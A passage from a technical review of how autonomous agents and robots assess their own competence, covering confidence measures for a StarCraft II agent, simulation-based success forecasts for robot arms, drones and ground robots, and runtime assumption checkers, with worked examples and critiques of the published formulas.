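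| Action probabilities | Normalized entropy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | −1 |

The 0.97 is the probability that the agent will choose that action, and neither it nor the confidence of 0.76 is the probability of success. Training raises the probability of actions that earned reward in the past, so if conditions change, or if training taught the agent a bad habit, the policy can assign a probability of 0.97 to a mistake. Confidence can also be low when the choice is safe. If the agent has two equally good routes around an obstacle, its confidence is 0 even though either route works.

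### The battles

SRI's task ran in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. The agent commands a Blue force that starts at the bottom of the map and must destroy a command center at the top. Three lanes lead there, and obstacles may block any of them. Red units guard buildings in the side lanes. If Blue defeats the guards, it usually gains tanks from a Factory or aircraft called Banshees from a Starport. Banshees are a great advantage because they fly over obstacles and Red has no anti-aircraft units at the command center. Blue's starting infantry (Marines or Marauders), the obstacles and the number of enemies vary randomly between runs.

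In 1,000 recorded runs, the agent destroyed the command center in 36%, lost all its units in 25%, and ran out of time in the other 39%. In *IxDRL*, a later paper that includes the same task, Sequeira and Gervasio (2023) say they deliberately trained their agents to less than optimal performance, which left many failures to study.

The agent gives a separate order to each of four unit types, so SRI computed confidence and riskiness for each type, along with their averages across types. With the other three measures, each run had 13 series of numbers. Confidence was high for orders to Banshees and low for orders to tanks.

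### Seven patterns of play

SRI then grouped the runs by these 13 series alone, without using the battle results. Because the runs differ in length, it compared them with dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses two series to line up their similar parts. Eight groups scored best on a standard measure of how well groups separate, but one of them contained only one run, so SRI used the next-best division, which had seven groups.

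| Group | What happened | Value | Confidence | Goal conduciveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Marauders attacked the command center or a side building and failed or died | −0.48 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 1 | Marauders took a side building and gained tanks, then wandered | −0.71 | −0.37 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Marines attacked an exposed command center, or attacked a side building and died | −0.39 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
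| 3 | Marines gained tanks, then died attacking the other side building; the tanks wandered | −0.69 | −0.26 | 0.00 |
| 4 | Marines took a Starport and gained Banshees, which destroyed the command center | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| 5 | As in group 4, but all the Marines died after the Banshees arrived (three runs) | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| 6 | Marines took both side buildings and gained tanks, then wandered | −0.65 | −0.25 | 0.02 |

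The main split was between runs that began with Marines and runs that began with Marauders. Banshees set the two groups with the highest value apart from the rest. Tanks appeared in the three groups with the lowest confidence. Sequeira and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent never learned to use them well. A commander could therefore send the agent to maps with a Starport and keep it away from maps where it can only win tanks. CAML's coverage measure concerns conditions like these, but the paper doesn't report a coverage score.

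SRI used these measures to form the groups, so the differences between the rows are weaker evidence than they look. The stronger evidence is that the groups also match events in the battles, such as the arrival of aircraft. But that match may partly result from the separate series for each unit type, which could reveal which units were on the field without showing how well the agent used them.

Incongruity contributes almost nothing here, since its group averages all lie between −0.01 and 0.01, although the researchers write that it shows the agent clearly overestimating or underestimating some situations. Good and bad surprises cancel when averaged over a whole run, so the measure may still be informative at single moments.

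Average confidence fell as runs went on, and the groups in which tanks wandered probably contain many of the runs that timed out. These groups' low averages may come largely from the long stretch after the agent got stuck, when a warning would be of little use.

### What drives each measure

SRI used SHAP to find which features of a battle raise or lower a measure. MindfuL uses the same method to find its most influential topics. SHAP adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. It starts from the average prediction, reveals the inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction. The change depends on the order in which the inputs are revealed, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders.

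Suppose, with made-up figures, that average confidence in orders to Banshees is 0.8. The prediction falls to 0.5 if SHAP adds only the fact that the Banshees have turned away from the command center, to 0.7 if it adds only the fact that the ground troops are fighting Marauders, and to 0.1 if it adds both. The turn lowers the prediction by 0.3 if added first and by 0.6 if added second, so its share is the average, 0.45. The fighting lowers it by 0.1 if added first and by 0.4 if added second, so its share is 0.25. The two shares add up to the full drop of 0.7.

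SRI trained collections of small decision trees to predict each measure from 529 features that people can understand, such as distances, unit health and current orders. The features that most affected value were the distance to the command center and the enemy, the health of both forces and whether Blue was attacking the command center. The trees predicted goal conduciveness and incongruity poorly, so SRI left those two measures out.

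The example above is based on a real run, in which confidence in orders to Banshees dropped suddenly at about step 85. The replay showed the aircraft turning away from the command center while Blue units began to attack Red Marauders, and SHAP identified the same features. The researchers conclude that the Banshees had to help the ground troops, and suggest retraining the agent so that its ground troops avoid combat once it has aircraft. This finding is useful to a developer but would have helped an operator less, because confidence fell at about the time the aircraft visibly changed course. The researchers don't report whether the agent lost that battle.

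SHAP explains the trees' predictions, so its explanations depend on the trees' accuracy. SRI tested the trees on a random fifth of the time steps. Neighboring steps in a battle are nearly identical, so most test steps had close copies in the training data, and the trees may do worse on new battles. Holding out whole runs would be a fairer test. The paper's count of about 1.3 million training steps also looks wrong, since 1,000 runs averaging 160 steps contain only 160,000. The paper probably misplaced a power of ten.

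### What viewers learned from video clips

The 2022 paper included no user study, so it can't show whether operators would understand the measures or make better decisions with them. SRI had tested an earlier version on people. For *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Sequeira and Gervasio trained three agents to play Frogger, in which a frog must cross a road and then a river by jumping on logs. One agent played well. The second could see cars from so far away that it became too cautious. The third received such a heavy penalty for falling into the river that it learned never to jump onto a log.

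SRI recruited 82 people online and analyzed the answers of 77. Participants watched short clips of the agents, then judged how far each agent could get and where it needed practice. The software had selected the clips in 11 ways, such as by picking an agent's rarest situations or least certain decisions.

None of the 11 selections gave people an accurate picture of all three agents. When the clips showed only unfavorable or uncertain moments, people underrated the best agent. A mix of common and rare situations worked well overall, but a clip with one example of everything led to poor judgments, perhaps because it confused people. These results matter for the design of operator alerts, because an operator who is alerted only when a machine is in trouble also sees a selection of bad moments and may come to trust the machine too little.

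The third agent exposed a flaw in the scoring. SRI checked viewers' answers about where each agent needed practice against the places where it had died. This agent never died in the river because it never went in, so viewers who correctly said it needed practice there lowered the measured accuracy. Any record of competence based on past failures can omit tasks that a machine never attempts.

The study used measures for a simpler kind of agent, and the participants thought they were watching human players. It supports the general idea that people need several kinds of evidence, but it doesn't validate the five measures from 2022.

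### Description or prediction

The 2023 toolkit added two measures, stochasticity and familiarity. The first estimates aleatoric uncertainty from the spread of the rewards the agent's model predicts. The second estimates epistemic uncertainty from how closely several separately trained models of the environment agree on what will happen next. The StarCraft agent's algorithm supported neither, so the agent had no direct measure of how far a battle differed from its training.

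The toolkit's other tests show how hard its readings are to interpret. In the game Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, Sequeira and Gervasio found the highest stochasticity in a group of 70 runs with the same length and score. They suggest that the agent received different rewards in situations that looked the same to it. If so, the measure registered the agent's inability to tell those situations apart as chance.

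A simulated one-legged robot called Hopper performed very well, but its average confidence was −0.8, compared with roughly 0 for the StarCraft agent that won 36% of its battles. SRI used a different formula for Hopper's continuous movements, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Hopper's confidence in controlling its foot joint was lowest in mid-air, where moving the foot has little effect, so an alert at that moment would be a false alarm.

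Other researchers have used entropy as a warning signal. In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) used it to detect situations absent from training and found it highly competitive with established methods in their test environments. *YRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for deciding when an agent should hand control to an expert, includes triggers based on entropy and on the gap between the top two probabilities. The agent in *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (2026) consults a teacher model whenever its normalized entropy passes a threshold. An agent that strongly favors a wrong action would not trigger a handover under any of these rules. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) adds a separate detector for unfamiliar observations, which could catch some of those cases.

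SRI's measures have so far served mainly to describe behavior. In the Frogger paper, Sequeira and Gervasio wrote that they were making no direct claims about problems with an agent's policy. The StarCraft averages are also a weak guide to failure. Average confidence separates the groups with wandering tanks from the rest, but it differed little between group 2 (0.31), which includes runs where the Marines died, and group 4 (0.36), which won with Banshees.

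SRI already had the data to test properly whether confidence predicts wins. It could have averaged confidence over the first 20 steps of each run and checked how well that average separated wins from other runs. It could also have used half the runs to convert confidence into a probability of winning, then scored the forecasts on the other half. Forecasting a 36% chance of winning every time would give a Brier score of about 0.23, so the confidence-based forecasts would need a lower score than that. They would also need to beat a simple rule based on the starting infantry and whether the map has a Starport, which a commander could apply without looking inside the agent.

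## How Draper and the University of Colorado forecast a robot's success by simulation

Researchers at Draper, an engineering laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and at the University of Colorado Boulder tried to estimate an agent's chance of success directly, whereas SRI measured how strongly an agent prefers one action to another. Their software simulates the agent doing the job many times and counts how often the agent gets the result the user wants. DARPA funded the group's studies of a robot arm, a delivery agent, a ground robot and a drone under a single contract.

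### Rehearsing the task

Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, set out the procedure:

1. The developers record an agent taking random actions and train a neural network on the recordings. The network becomes a world model, which predicts what state will follow from a state and an action.
2. The agent observes its real starting state once. A planner then proposes many sequences of actions, estimates the reward from each and takes the first action of the best one. The world model draws a possible next state, and the planner chooses again from there until the simulated task ends.
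3. The software repeats the whole simulation from the same start. The runs differ because the world model draws each state at random.
4. The user names a result, and the software reports how many of the runs reached it.

In one test, a simulated arm had to push a ball to a target. From 100 runs with the same start, the software reported "83% confidence in ball reaching target within 15 seconds" and a 4% chance that the ball would exceed 0.8 meters per second. A user can estimate the chances of other outcomes from the same 100 runs. With so few runs, sampling error means the true probability behind the 83% figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 89%, even if the world model is perfect.

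Training on random actions keeps the world model independent of any one task. Acharya and colleagues argue that it also explores the environment thoroughly, but that seems doubtful for some machines. Random commands rarely hold an aircraft level for long, so the recordings may contain little steady flight, which is most of what a competent pilot does.

### Why long forecasts need a memory

Each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction, so small errors accumulate over a long run. A simple world model predicts the next state from the current state and action alone. Acharya and colleagues instead use the whole history of the run. If *s* stands for a state and *a* for an action, the probability of a run of *T* steps is

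*p*(*s*₁, …, *s*_T | *s*₀, *a*₀, …, *a*_T₋₁) = ∏ₜ *p*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*₀, …, *s*ₜ, *a*₀, …, *a*ₜ).

The history matters most when the model can't observe something important. Suppose an arm has full strength on half of all days and half strength on the others, and it can push the ball to the target in time only on full-strength days. The true chance of success on an unknown day is 50%. A model with memory can keep the simulated arm at the same strength throughout a run, so about half its runs fail. A model without memory draws a new strength at every step. Over 50 steps the draws average roughly three-quarters strength, so nearly all the runs succeed or nearly all fail, depending on whether that is enough, and the forecast is close to 100% or 0%.

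The group's model is a recurrent variational autoencoder. "Recurrent" means it carries a summary of the past from step to step. At each step it also draws a random quantity *z*, called a latent variable, which selects one of the possible futures. The model can therefore predict that a ball will roll left or right but not straight ahead, whereas a single bell curve covering both directions would make straight ahead the most likely.

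During training, a second network called an encoder supplies *z*, and the software minimizes

Σₜ { −E[log *p*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | history, *z*ₜ)] + β *D*(*q*(*z*ₜ | history) ‖ *p*(*z*ₜ)) }.

The first term penalizes the model for giving a low probability to what happened next. The second term, the relative entropy that MindfuL also uses to compare scenes, keeps the encoder's distribution *q* close to a simple distribution *p*, from which the software can draw *z* once it has discarded the encoder. The researchers raise the weight β from zero to above 1 during training so that neither term dominates the other.

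They compared this model with two simpler ones. One has a memory but gives only one forecast for each start. The other draws each next state from a bell curve but has no memory. In the CartPole task, a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright, and in Pusher the arm must deliver the ball to the target at low speed. Some versions of the tasks added noise to the actions, and one version of Pusher hid the arm's strength, which varied from 50% to 100%. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better, over 1,000 forecasts for each task.

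| Task | Memory and randomness | Randomness, no memory | Memory, single forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, no noise | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.139 |
| CartPole, noise | 0.175 | 0.313 | 0.485 |
| Pusher, no noise | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.139 |
| Pusher, noise | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| Pusher, hidden strength | 0.060 | 0.211 | 0.141 |

The group's model scored best in every comparison, and its lead was largest where the simpler models lacked something the task required. The single-forecast model always outputs a probability of 0% or 100%, so its Brier score equals its error rate, which was 48.5% in noisy CartPole. Both simpler models scored worse there than a constant 50% forecast, which always scores 0.25.

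When the arm's strength was hidden, the memoryless model did much worse than the other two. Its forecasts for Pusher also clustered near 0% and 100%, as the example of the strong and weak arm would suggest. But it did badly in Pusher even without noise or hidden strength, so accumulated error probably explains part of the gap. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of memory, because the best-performing model also represents chance more flexibly. Testing a bell-curve model with memory would have separated the two effects.

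These tests do measure fidelity, but like BAE's scores, their results are hard to interpret without the success rate. If the arm with hidden strength succeeded from 94% of the starts, a constant forecast of 94% would do as well as the group's model.

### From simulated runs to a score

Outcome assessment turns simulated runs into an estimate of whether the agent will reach the user's chosen result. The simplest method is to report the share of runs that succeed, as in the ball example. The Colorado researchers also wanted a score that shows how far the agent is likely to exceed or fall short of its target.

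Their current formula comes from *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025). It numbers the possible outcomes from worst to best, and the user picks the lowest acceptable one, *z*\*. If *P*(*j*) is the share of simulated runs that end in outcome *j*, then

*U* = Σ (*j* − *z*\* + 1) *P*(*j*), over outcomes at or above *z*\*,

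*L* = Σ (*z*\* − *j*) *P*(*j*), over outcomes below *z*\*,

score = (*U* − *L*) / (*U* + *L*).

The score ranges from −1, when every simulated run falls short, to 1, when none does. Suppose a drone's software simulates ten flights. In one flight the drone visits four targets, in five it visits three, in three it visits two, and in one it visits none.

| User's minimum | Flights that meet it | *U* | *L* | Score | Label |
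|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 targets | 90% | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.78 | Very good |
| 3 targets | 60% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.08 | Fair |
| 4 targets | 10% | 0.1 | 1.5 | −0.88 | Very bad |

The labels are meant for operators. "Very good" covers scores above 0.5, which Conlon and colleagues describe as high certainty that the machine will achieve the outcome.

The formula doesn't support that description. Suppose an operator needs at least 40% of the battery left, and nine simulated flights in ten land with 39% while the tenth lands with 90%. If the software numbers outcomes in steps of one percentage point, as the drone study did, *U* is 51 × 0.1 = 5.1 and *L* is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. The plan fails nine times in ten but scores 0.70, or "very good". With ten-point bands instead, the same flights score −0.2, or "bad".

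Israelsen and colleagues considered a version of the score that ignores margins but decided it was too coarse, because it doesn't show how far the machine will exceed or miss the standard. In the battery example, this version would be the share of successes minus the share of failures, or −0.8. An operator who must meet a firm minimum needs that number or, better, the percentage of successes. The weighted score suits cases where a near miss does little harm.

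The formula improves on the group's earlier practice of scoring the total reward. In the drone study, the reward function gives 10 points for each target visited and deducts only 0.01 for each time step on the ground after a crash, so the total would hardly reflect the loss of the aircraft. With the formula, an operator can ask directly about battery, timing or targets.

### The five factors

Outcome assessment is one of five factors in a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. Israelsen and colleagues divide a machine's self-assessment this way because a plan can fail for different reasons.

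| Factor | Question | Implementation in the framework paper |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Did the machine understand what the user wants? | None |
| Model and data validity | Does its model match the real world? | None |
| Solver quality | Is its planning method good enough for this task? | Working |
| Outcome assessment | Will its plan lead to acceptable results? | Working |
| Past experience | How did it do on similar tasks before? | None |

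Solver quality compares the machine's planner with a trusted one that needs more time or computing power. The machine usually can't run the trusted planner in the field, so the developers train a neural network beforehand to predict what rewards that planner would get. A score of 1 means the two planners do equally well. A score near 0 means the machine's own planner does much worse, and a score near 2 means it does much better. (The printed formula has its sign the wrong way round, so anyone who programs it should check that a worse planner scores below 1.)

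Israelsen and colleagues tried this on the doughnut truck. On a map with 13 intersections, planners that looked six or more steps ahead did about as well as the trusted one. On a map with 45 intersections, planners that looked seven or ten steps ahead did far worse than a trusted planner that looked 25 ahead. The score therefore detected a loss of competence that a test on the small map alone would have missed. Looking further ahead didn't always help. On the large map, a planner that looked only one step ahead scored 0.83, better than those that looked between 4 and 19 ahead. The researchers suggest that the planners in this middle range could foresee the motorcycle gang well enough to hesitate but not well enough to get past it.

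The method assumes that the model is adequate, so a solver can score high even when the model is bad. A separate factor is meant to check the model, and the group later built a first version of it.

### When to forecast again

*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) proposes that a robot repeat its forecast only when it observes something that was improbable in its simulations. Repeating the forecast every second would also keep it current as the terrain changes, but would take a lot of computing.

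The software stores the range of states it predicted for each moment of the task. As the robot proceeds, it compares each observation with the stored predictions by means of the surprise index, the total probability of all the outcomes less likely than the one observed:

SI(*e*) = Σ *p*(*i*), over all outcomes *i* with *p*(*i*) < *p*(*e*).

A low index means the observation was surprising. Suppose the predicted chances of seeing 0, 1, 2 or 3 craters are 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03. If the robot sees two craters, only three would have been less likely, so the index is 0.03. That is below the threshold of 0.05, so the robot simulates the rest of the task again from where it is. If it sees one crater, the index is 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10, and the robot keeps the old forecast.

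Taken literally, the formula gives the wrong result when the robot is very confident and correct. If the robot assigns a 97% probability to seeing no craters and sees none, the index is again 0.03 and triggers a new forecast. Including the observed outcome's own probability would fix this by raising the index to 1. But it would also raise the index for two craters in the first example to 0.10, so that observation would no longer trigger a new forecast. The problem largely disappears for continuous quantities such as position.

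### The delivery experiment

The 2023 paper tested the method on a simulated agent that had to deliver cargo to one of three destinations on a 50-by-50 grid. Craters damaged the agent, and hitting enough of them ended the delivery. Dust zones, usually near craters, made its movements erratic. The researchers had trained the agent on empty terrain, so it hadn't learned to avoid either hazard and protected itself mainly by choosing the destination with the best forecast.

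In the static condition, the agent knew where all the obstacles were. In the changing condition, the researchers moved the obstacles at the tenth time step without telling it, though it could see those within ten squares. They compared three ways of choosing a destination, with 100 attempts for each in each condition:

- The agent chose at random.
- It forecast once, at the start, and went to the most promising destination.
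- It forecast at the start and again after any surprising count of craters or dust zones, changing destination if another now looked better.

On static terrain, agents using either forecasting method delivered significantly more cargo than one choosing at random, and the two methods didn't differ significantly from each other. On changing terrain, the agent that could update its forecast delivered more than the other two. The text gives no delivery counts, but its significance tests imply that the method of choosing accounted for about 23% of the variation in deliveries in each condition, a substantial effect.

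A second experiment kept the destination fixed and varied the difficulty of the terrain. In 100 runs the terrain started clear, filled with obstacles at step 10 and cleared again at step 30. In another 100 the order was reversed. The agent's confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they cleared. Tracking both changes matters for labor as well as safety, because a monitor that could only lower its estimate would leave a person supervising a robot that no longer needed supervision.

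### A robot, some sandbags and a cardboard box

In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) applied the method to a real wheeled robot in a 4-by-10-meter laboratory area. They used the surprise index as a first working version of the model-validity factor. Each second, the software calculated the index separately for the robot's position along three axes and kept the lowest value.

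The world model was a detailed commercial-style simulator containing a copy of the robot, not a learned network. The researchers ran each of three situations 20 times in simulation and 20 times with the real robot. In the first, the model included a rough patch on the robot's route. In the second, the model omitted the patch. In the third, the model omitted an obstacle that blocked the route. In the real runs, the rough patch was made of sandbags and the obstacle was a cardboard box.

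| Situation | Average index, simulation | Average index, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough patch missing from model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Obstacle missing from model | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The index fell in the right order both times, though the real sandbags lowered it much less than the simulated patch did. An average near 0.9, as in the first row, is a bad sign because it suggests that the model predicted far more variation in position than occurred. If the predicted spread matched the real spread, the index for a single axis would average 0.5, and the lowest of three would average less. In part of the study the researchers set a minimum spread of 1 meter, which would cause such an overestimate. With that minimum, a stuck robot must fall about 2 meters behind its predicted position before the index drops below 0.05.

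A wide spread does prevent false alarms. A perfectly calibrated model would cross the 0.05 threshold by chance in one check out of 20 on each axis, or about three times a minute. Each crossing would call for a new forecast, which took 46 seconds, compared with 0.003 seconds to check the index.

The researchers also tried seven thresholds in simulation. Higher thresholds triggered more forecasts and brought the robot's reported confidence closer to what they call the ground truth, which was the same forecast recomputed at every step. The result therefore shows how closely occasional forecasting matches constant forecasting, but not whether either correctly predicted the robot's arrival.

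In ten live demonstrations, the first author acted as the supervisor. The robot stopped at the box, added it to its world model and reported "very bad confidence". After he steered it around the box by remote control, it reported "very good confidence" and finished alone. The index responded because the robot had stopped moving, which a supervisor watching the video could also see. The same method gave the delivery agent a more useful warning because it monitored the number of craters in view, so the agent could change course before reaching them.

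The outcome formula printed in this paper can't give a value below 0.5, but the label "very bad" covers values under 0.25. The robot's software must have used a different formula, so the printed one isn't reliable for reproducing the robot's scores.

### The 2025 drone study

The drone study applied outcome assessment to a simulated surveillance mission. The aircraft was a fixed-wing model with a 2.6-meter wingspan and a mass of 2.6 kilograms. It started at an altitude of 150 meters with a random heading and speed, and had 60 seconds to pass within 25 meters of as many of six targets as it could. Conlon and colleagues ran the mission in still air and in a constant wind of about 7 meters per second.

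To train the drone's world model, the researchers recorded 40,000 one-minute flights with random controls in Gazebo, the robot simulator that BAE also used. That is about 667 hours of flying, which would be hard to collect with a real aircraft because random controls could crash it. They trained the network to predict ten seconds ahead, and the planner used those predictions to choose the aircraft's actions.

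The software then simulated 25 missions in each wind and scored three outcomes.

| Outcome | Still air, mean (standard deviation) | Wind, mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery left | 52% (23) | 27% (23) |
| Time to first target | 17 s (4) | 16 s (8) |
| Targets visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) |

The wind hardly changed the average time to the first target but doubled its spread. Some windy flights got there sooner than any flight in still air, and others took until the last few seconds. The number of targets visited in the wind ranged from none to four. The drone would report "very good" confidence that it could visit at least three targets in still air, and an even chance in the wind. An operator who saw only the average number of targets visited, 3 in still air and 2.5 in the wind, might have missed how unreliable the windy flights were.

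The battery scores show how the confidence labels can mislead. For the goal of finishing with at least 40% of its battery, the drone would report "very good" confidence in still air and "very bad" confidence in the wind. If the battery levels roughly followed a bell curve, the drone would meet that goal on about 70% of still-air flights and 29% of windy ones. An operator who took "very good" to mean near certainty would be wrong on about 30% of the still-air flights.

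The scores for timing also look too high. The researchers report a score of 1.0 in both winds for any time limit above 20 seconds, but the formula gives exactly 1 only when no run misses the limit. Those scores can't all be right if some windy flights reached their first target near the end of the minute.

None of these forecasts has an accuracy figure. Conlon and colleagues never compared the drone's confidence with the results of a separate set of flights. They also ran the 25 missions in Gazebo itself and used the learned world model only to help the planner choose actions. Acharya and colleagues had tested whether a learned model could forecast the arm's performance, but this study only measured the aircraft's performance in its own environment and summarized the results, and 25 runs are few even for a summary.

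Simulating the 25 missions took an average of 46.7 seconds on a laptop, and scoring them took 0.0005 seconds. That wait is acceptable before takeoff, but in flight it would take up more than three-quarters of this mission. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop and wait as a ground robot can, and at 15 meters per second it would travel 700 meters before the new forecast arrived. To reduce the delay, the researchers suggest reusing earlier simulated runs, although a change in the weather could make those runs worthless.

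### When the world model is wrong

If a robot's world model doesn't include mud, every simulated run will take place on dry ground, and the robot will forecast success with high confidence even when its route leads into a swamp. Simulating more runs would only increase that confidence, because every run repeats the same mistake. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Their 2022 model covers only aleatoric uncertainty, and they planned to add epistemic uncertainty, particularly for conditions unlike those of training. In 2023, the same three researchers published a paper on forecasting both kinds.

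The delivery experiment was an easy test in this respect because its agent had a copy of the true environment, with the same rules for how actions lead to new states. Only the map could be wrong, and the agent could correct it by looking around. The agent's success shows the value of acting on new information when the rest of the model is right.

The group answers the objection with the model-validity factor. A robot can notice when its predictions fail, even though it can't know beforehand that its model is wrong. The sandbag experiment supports at least this claim, since the index fell when the robot crossed a rough patch missing from its model.

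But noticing the failure is not enough to correct the forecast. The new simulation uses the same world model, so it repeats the old error from a new starting point unless the robot can identify what it has encountered and add it to the model. Suppose a robot must cover 40 meters in 60 seconds. Its model assumes a speed of 1 meter per second, which would get it there in 40 seconds, but mud has halved its speed, so the trip will take 80.

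| Time elapsed | Distance covered | Predicted arrival | Real arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 40 s | 80 s |
| 10 s | 5 m | 45 s | 80 s |
| 20 s | 10 m | 50 s | 80 s |
| 40 s | 20 m | 60 s | 80 s |

The surprise index would trigger repeated alarms, and each time the robot would forecast that it could still arrive in time. It would predict failure only after 40 seconds, when it had covered half the distance.

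The 2024 study didn't test forecasts by a simulated robot that couldn't sense the rough patch. In that condition, the researchers measured only the index. When they measured forecasts, the robot had a sensor that recognized the patch, so it could add the patch to its model. Conlon and colleagues concede that their approach assumes a robot can detect and understand obstacles. A robot's sensors may not distinguish a concrete block from a cardboard box, though it could drive over only the box. They suggest that a human supervisor could supply such missing information.

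A simpler safeguard would be to treat repeated surprises as a reason to distrust the forecast. In the live demonstrations, the supervisor's screen already showed the model-validity factor beside the outcome score, so a person could see when the score came from a failing model. The software could also withhold the outcome score until its predictions matched events again.

None of this helps before departure, when the robot has no observations to compare with its predictions. A dispatcher deciding whether to send it into unfamiliar terrain has to rely on a forecast from an unchecked model, and the robot may already be in the swamp when its observations first differ from its predictions.

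## Checking whether design assumptions still hold during operation

The surprise index can show that a robot has fallen behind its forecast, but not why. The robot's designers often know what could go wrong. They assumed that its wheels would grip and its camera would return clear images, and they can write software to test those assumptions while the robot works. This software, called a runtime monitor, can raise an alarm or trigger a fallback. Researchers at Brigham Young University in Utah combined many small checks into a forecast of success. In DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, engineers used a few independent checks to decide when a taxiing aircraft should slow down or stop.

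### A checker for each assumption

*Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) describes the Utah method, which the Office of Naval Research helped fund. Its main example is a simulated robot that must reach its charger before a deadline, guided by an overhead camera. One program makes a map from the camera image, another plans a path, and a third drives the wheels. The mapping program assumes that the image has little noise and that only the charger is red. The planner assumes that nothing but the robot moves, and the driving program assumes that the robot goes straight at the expected speed.

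The designers list these assumptions and write an "alignment checker" for each one they can test. A checker is a small program that returns a yes-or-no answer or a number for how well the assumption holds. Designers can overlook an assumption, so they also write "progress checkers", which track general signs of trouble such as the robot's average speed and the share of the distance it has covered.

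The software smooths each alignment checker's output so that one bad camera frame has little lasting effect. If *v* is the latest output, the smoothed value *f* is

*f*(new) = 0.3 *f*(old) + 0.7 *v*.

When an assumption that held (1) fails and stays failed (0), *f* drops to 0.3, then 0.09, then 0.03. After a single false alarm, it rises back up to 0.79 one step later. The smoothed values and the progress readings form a list of numbers, called features, that describes the robot's situation at that moment.

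### From checks to a forecast

The planner first estimates the remaining time as if every assumption held. For the charger task it allows 4 seconds for each straight segment of the path, plus 1.2 times the path's length divided by the robot's top speed. The software then multiplies this by a scaling coefficient, η, which reflects how much longer the robot took in similar situations:

forecast total time = time elapsed + planned remaining time × η.

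A nearest-neighbor model supplies η. The researchers recorded the features at many moments of earlier runs, along with the ratio of actual to planned remaining time at each moment. In a new run, the model finds the recorded moments whose features are closest to the current ones. It makes a separate forecast from each of these neighbors and gives closer neighbors more weight. In the following invented run, 60 seconds have passed, the planned remaining time is 80 seconds, and the deadline is 220 seconds.

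| Neighbor | Weight | η | Forecast total time | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 148 s | Yes |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 180 s | Yes |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 260 s | No |
| 4 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 380 s | No |

The forecast chance of success is 70%, the total weight of the neighbors that finish in time. Cao and colleagues chose this model because it works reasonably well with little data and is easy to interpret. An engineer who doubts the forecast can look up the four earlier moments used to calculate it.

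### Tests on three tasks

| Task | Standard for success | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot drives to its charger | 60 to 300 seconds, depending on the maze | Two mazes, 41 runs each | Two other mazes, 41 runs each |
| Simulated robot crosses a grid where its moves sometimes go astray | Limits on steps and collisions | At most one wrong assumption about the grid | Two wrong assumptions |
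| Real Sawyer robot arm arranges nine blocks on a table | 300 seconds | 30 runs | 30 runs |

In all three tasks, the forecasts separated successes from failures well by halfway through the allowed time. Early on, the alignment checkers were more useful than the progress checkers, especially in the charger and block tasks, where an overhead camera shows the whole scene. The grid robot senses only the squares around it, so it had to move before it could detect that its assumptions were wrong.

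In the charger task, the researchers also compared the rate of violations with how long each run took. The two were strongly correlated in all four mazes (0.78 to 0.89). But the researchers had slowed the robot by adding camera noise, camera distortion, wheel drift or a wrong speed, and had written a checker for each of those faults. The tests show that checks for known faults can forecast the effects of those faults, but they provide much less evidence about coverage of faults that nobody anticipated.

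### Changes in the middle of a run

In some runs, the researchers added camera noise a minute into the charger task. The forecast based on alignment checkers fell at once, but the forecast based on progress checkers stayed high for a long time because the robot had done well until then. When they instead started with a noisy camera and then fixed it, the progress forecast was just as slow to recover.

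A damaged wheel exposed a weakness in the nearest-neighbor model. The robot began to drive in circles, drifting at least twice as severely as in any training run. The checkers detected the violations, but the software kept predicting success for a substantial time. The model always finds neighbors, however distant, and here they were probably runs with mild drift in which the robot still reached its destination.

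In the block task, a person moved each block as the arm reached for it during the first minute. The checker for moving objects should have caught this but malfunctioned, so the alignment forecast wrongly predicted success. The progress checkers registered the failed grasps, and within about 40 seconds the forecasts that used them gave a high probability of failure. (The person then stopped, and the arm finished in time.)

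On the grid, the researchers added walls after 15 steps. One checker detected them, but another stopped reporting a violation at the same moment, so the total number of violations didn't change. A monitor that displayed only this total would not have alerted an operator to the new walls. The alignment forecast dipped for only two steps. Later the robot kept hitting walls. No alignment checker covered collisions, but a progress checker counted them and lowered the forecast.

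### A second model to judge the first

Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, added a model that estimates whether the first model's prediction of success or failure is correct. The Office of Naval Research funded this work too. The second model is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, and it uses four inputs:

- the average distance to the nearest neighbors, which is large when the situation is unfamiliar
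- the probability the first model gives to its predicted outcome
- the time elapsed as a share of the forecast total
- the share of the task already done

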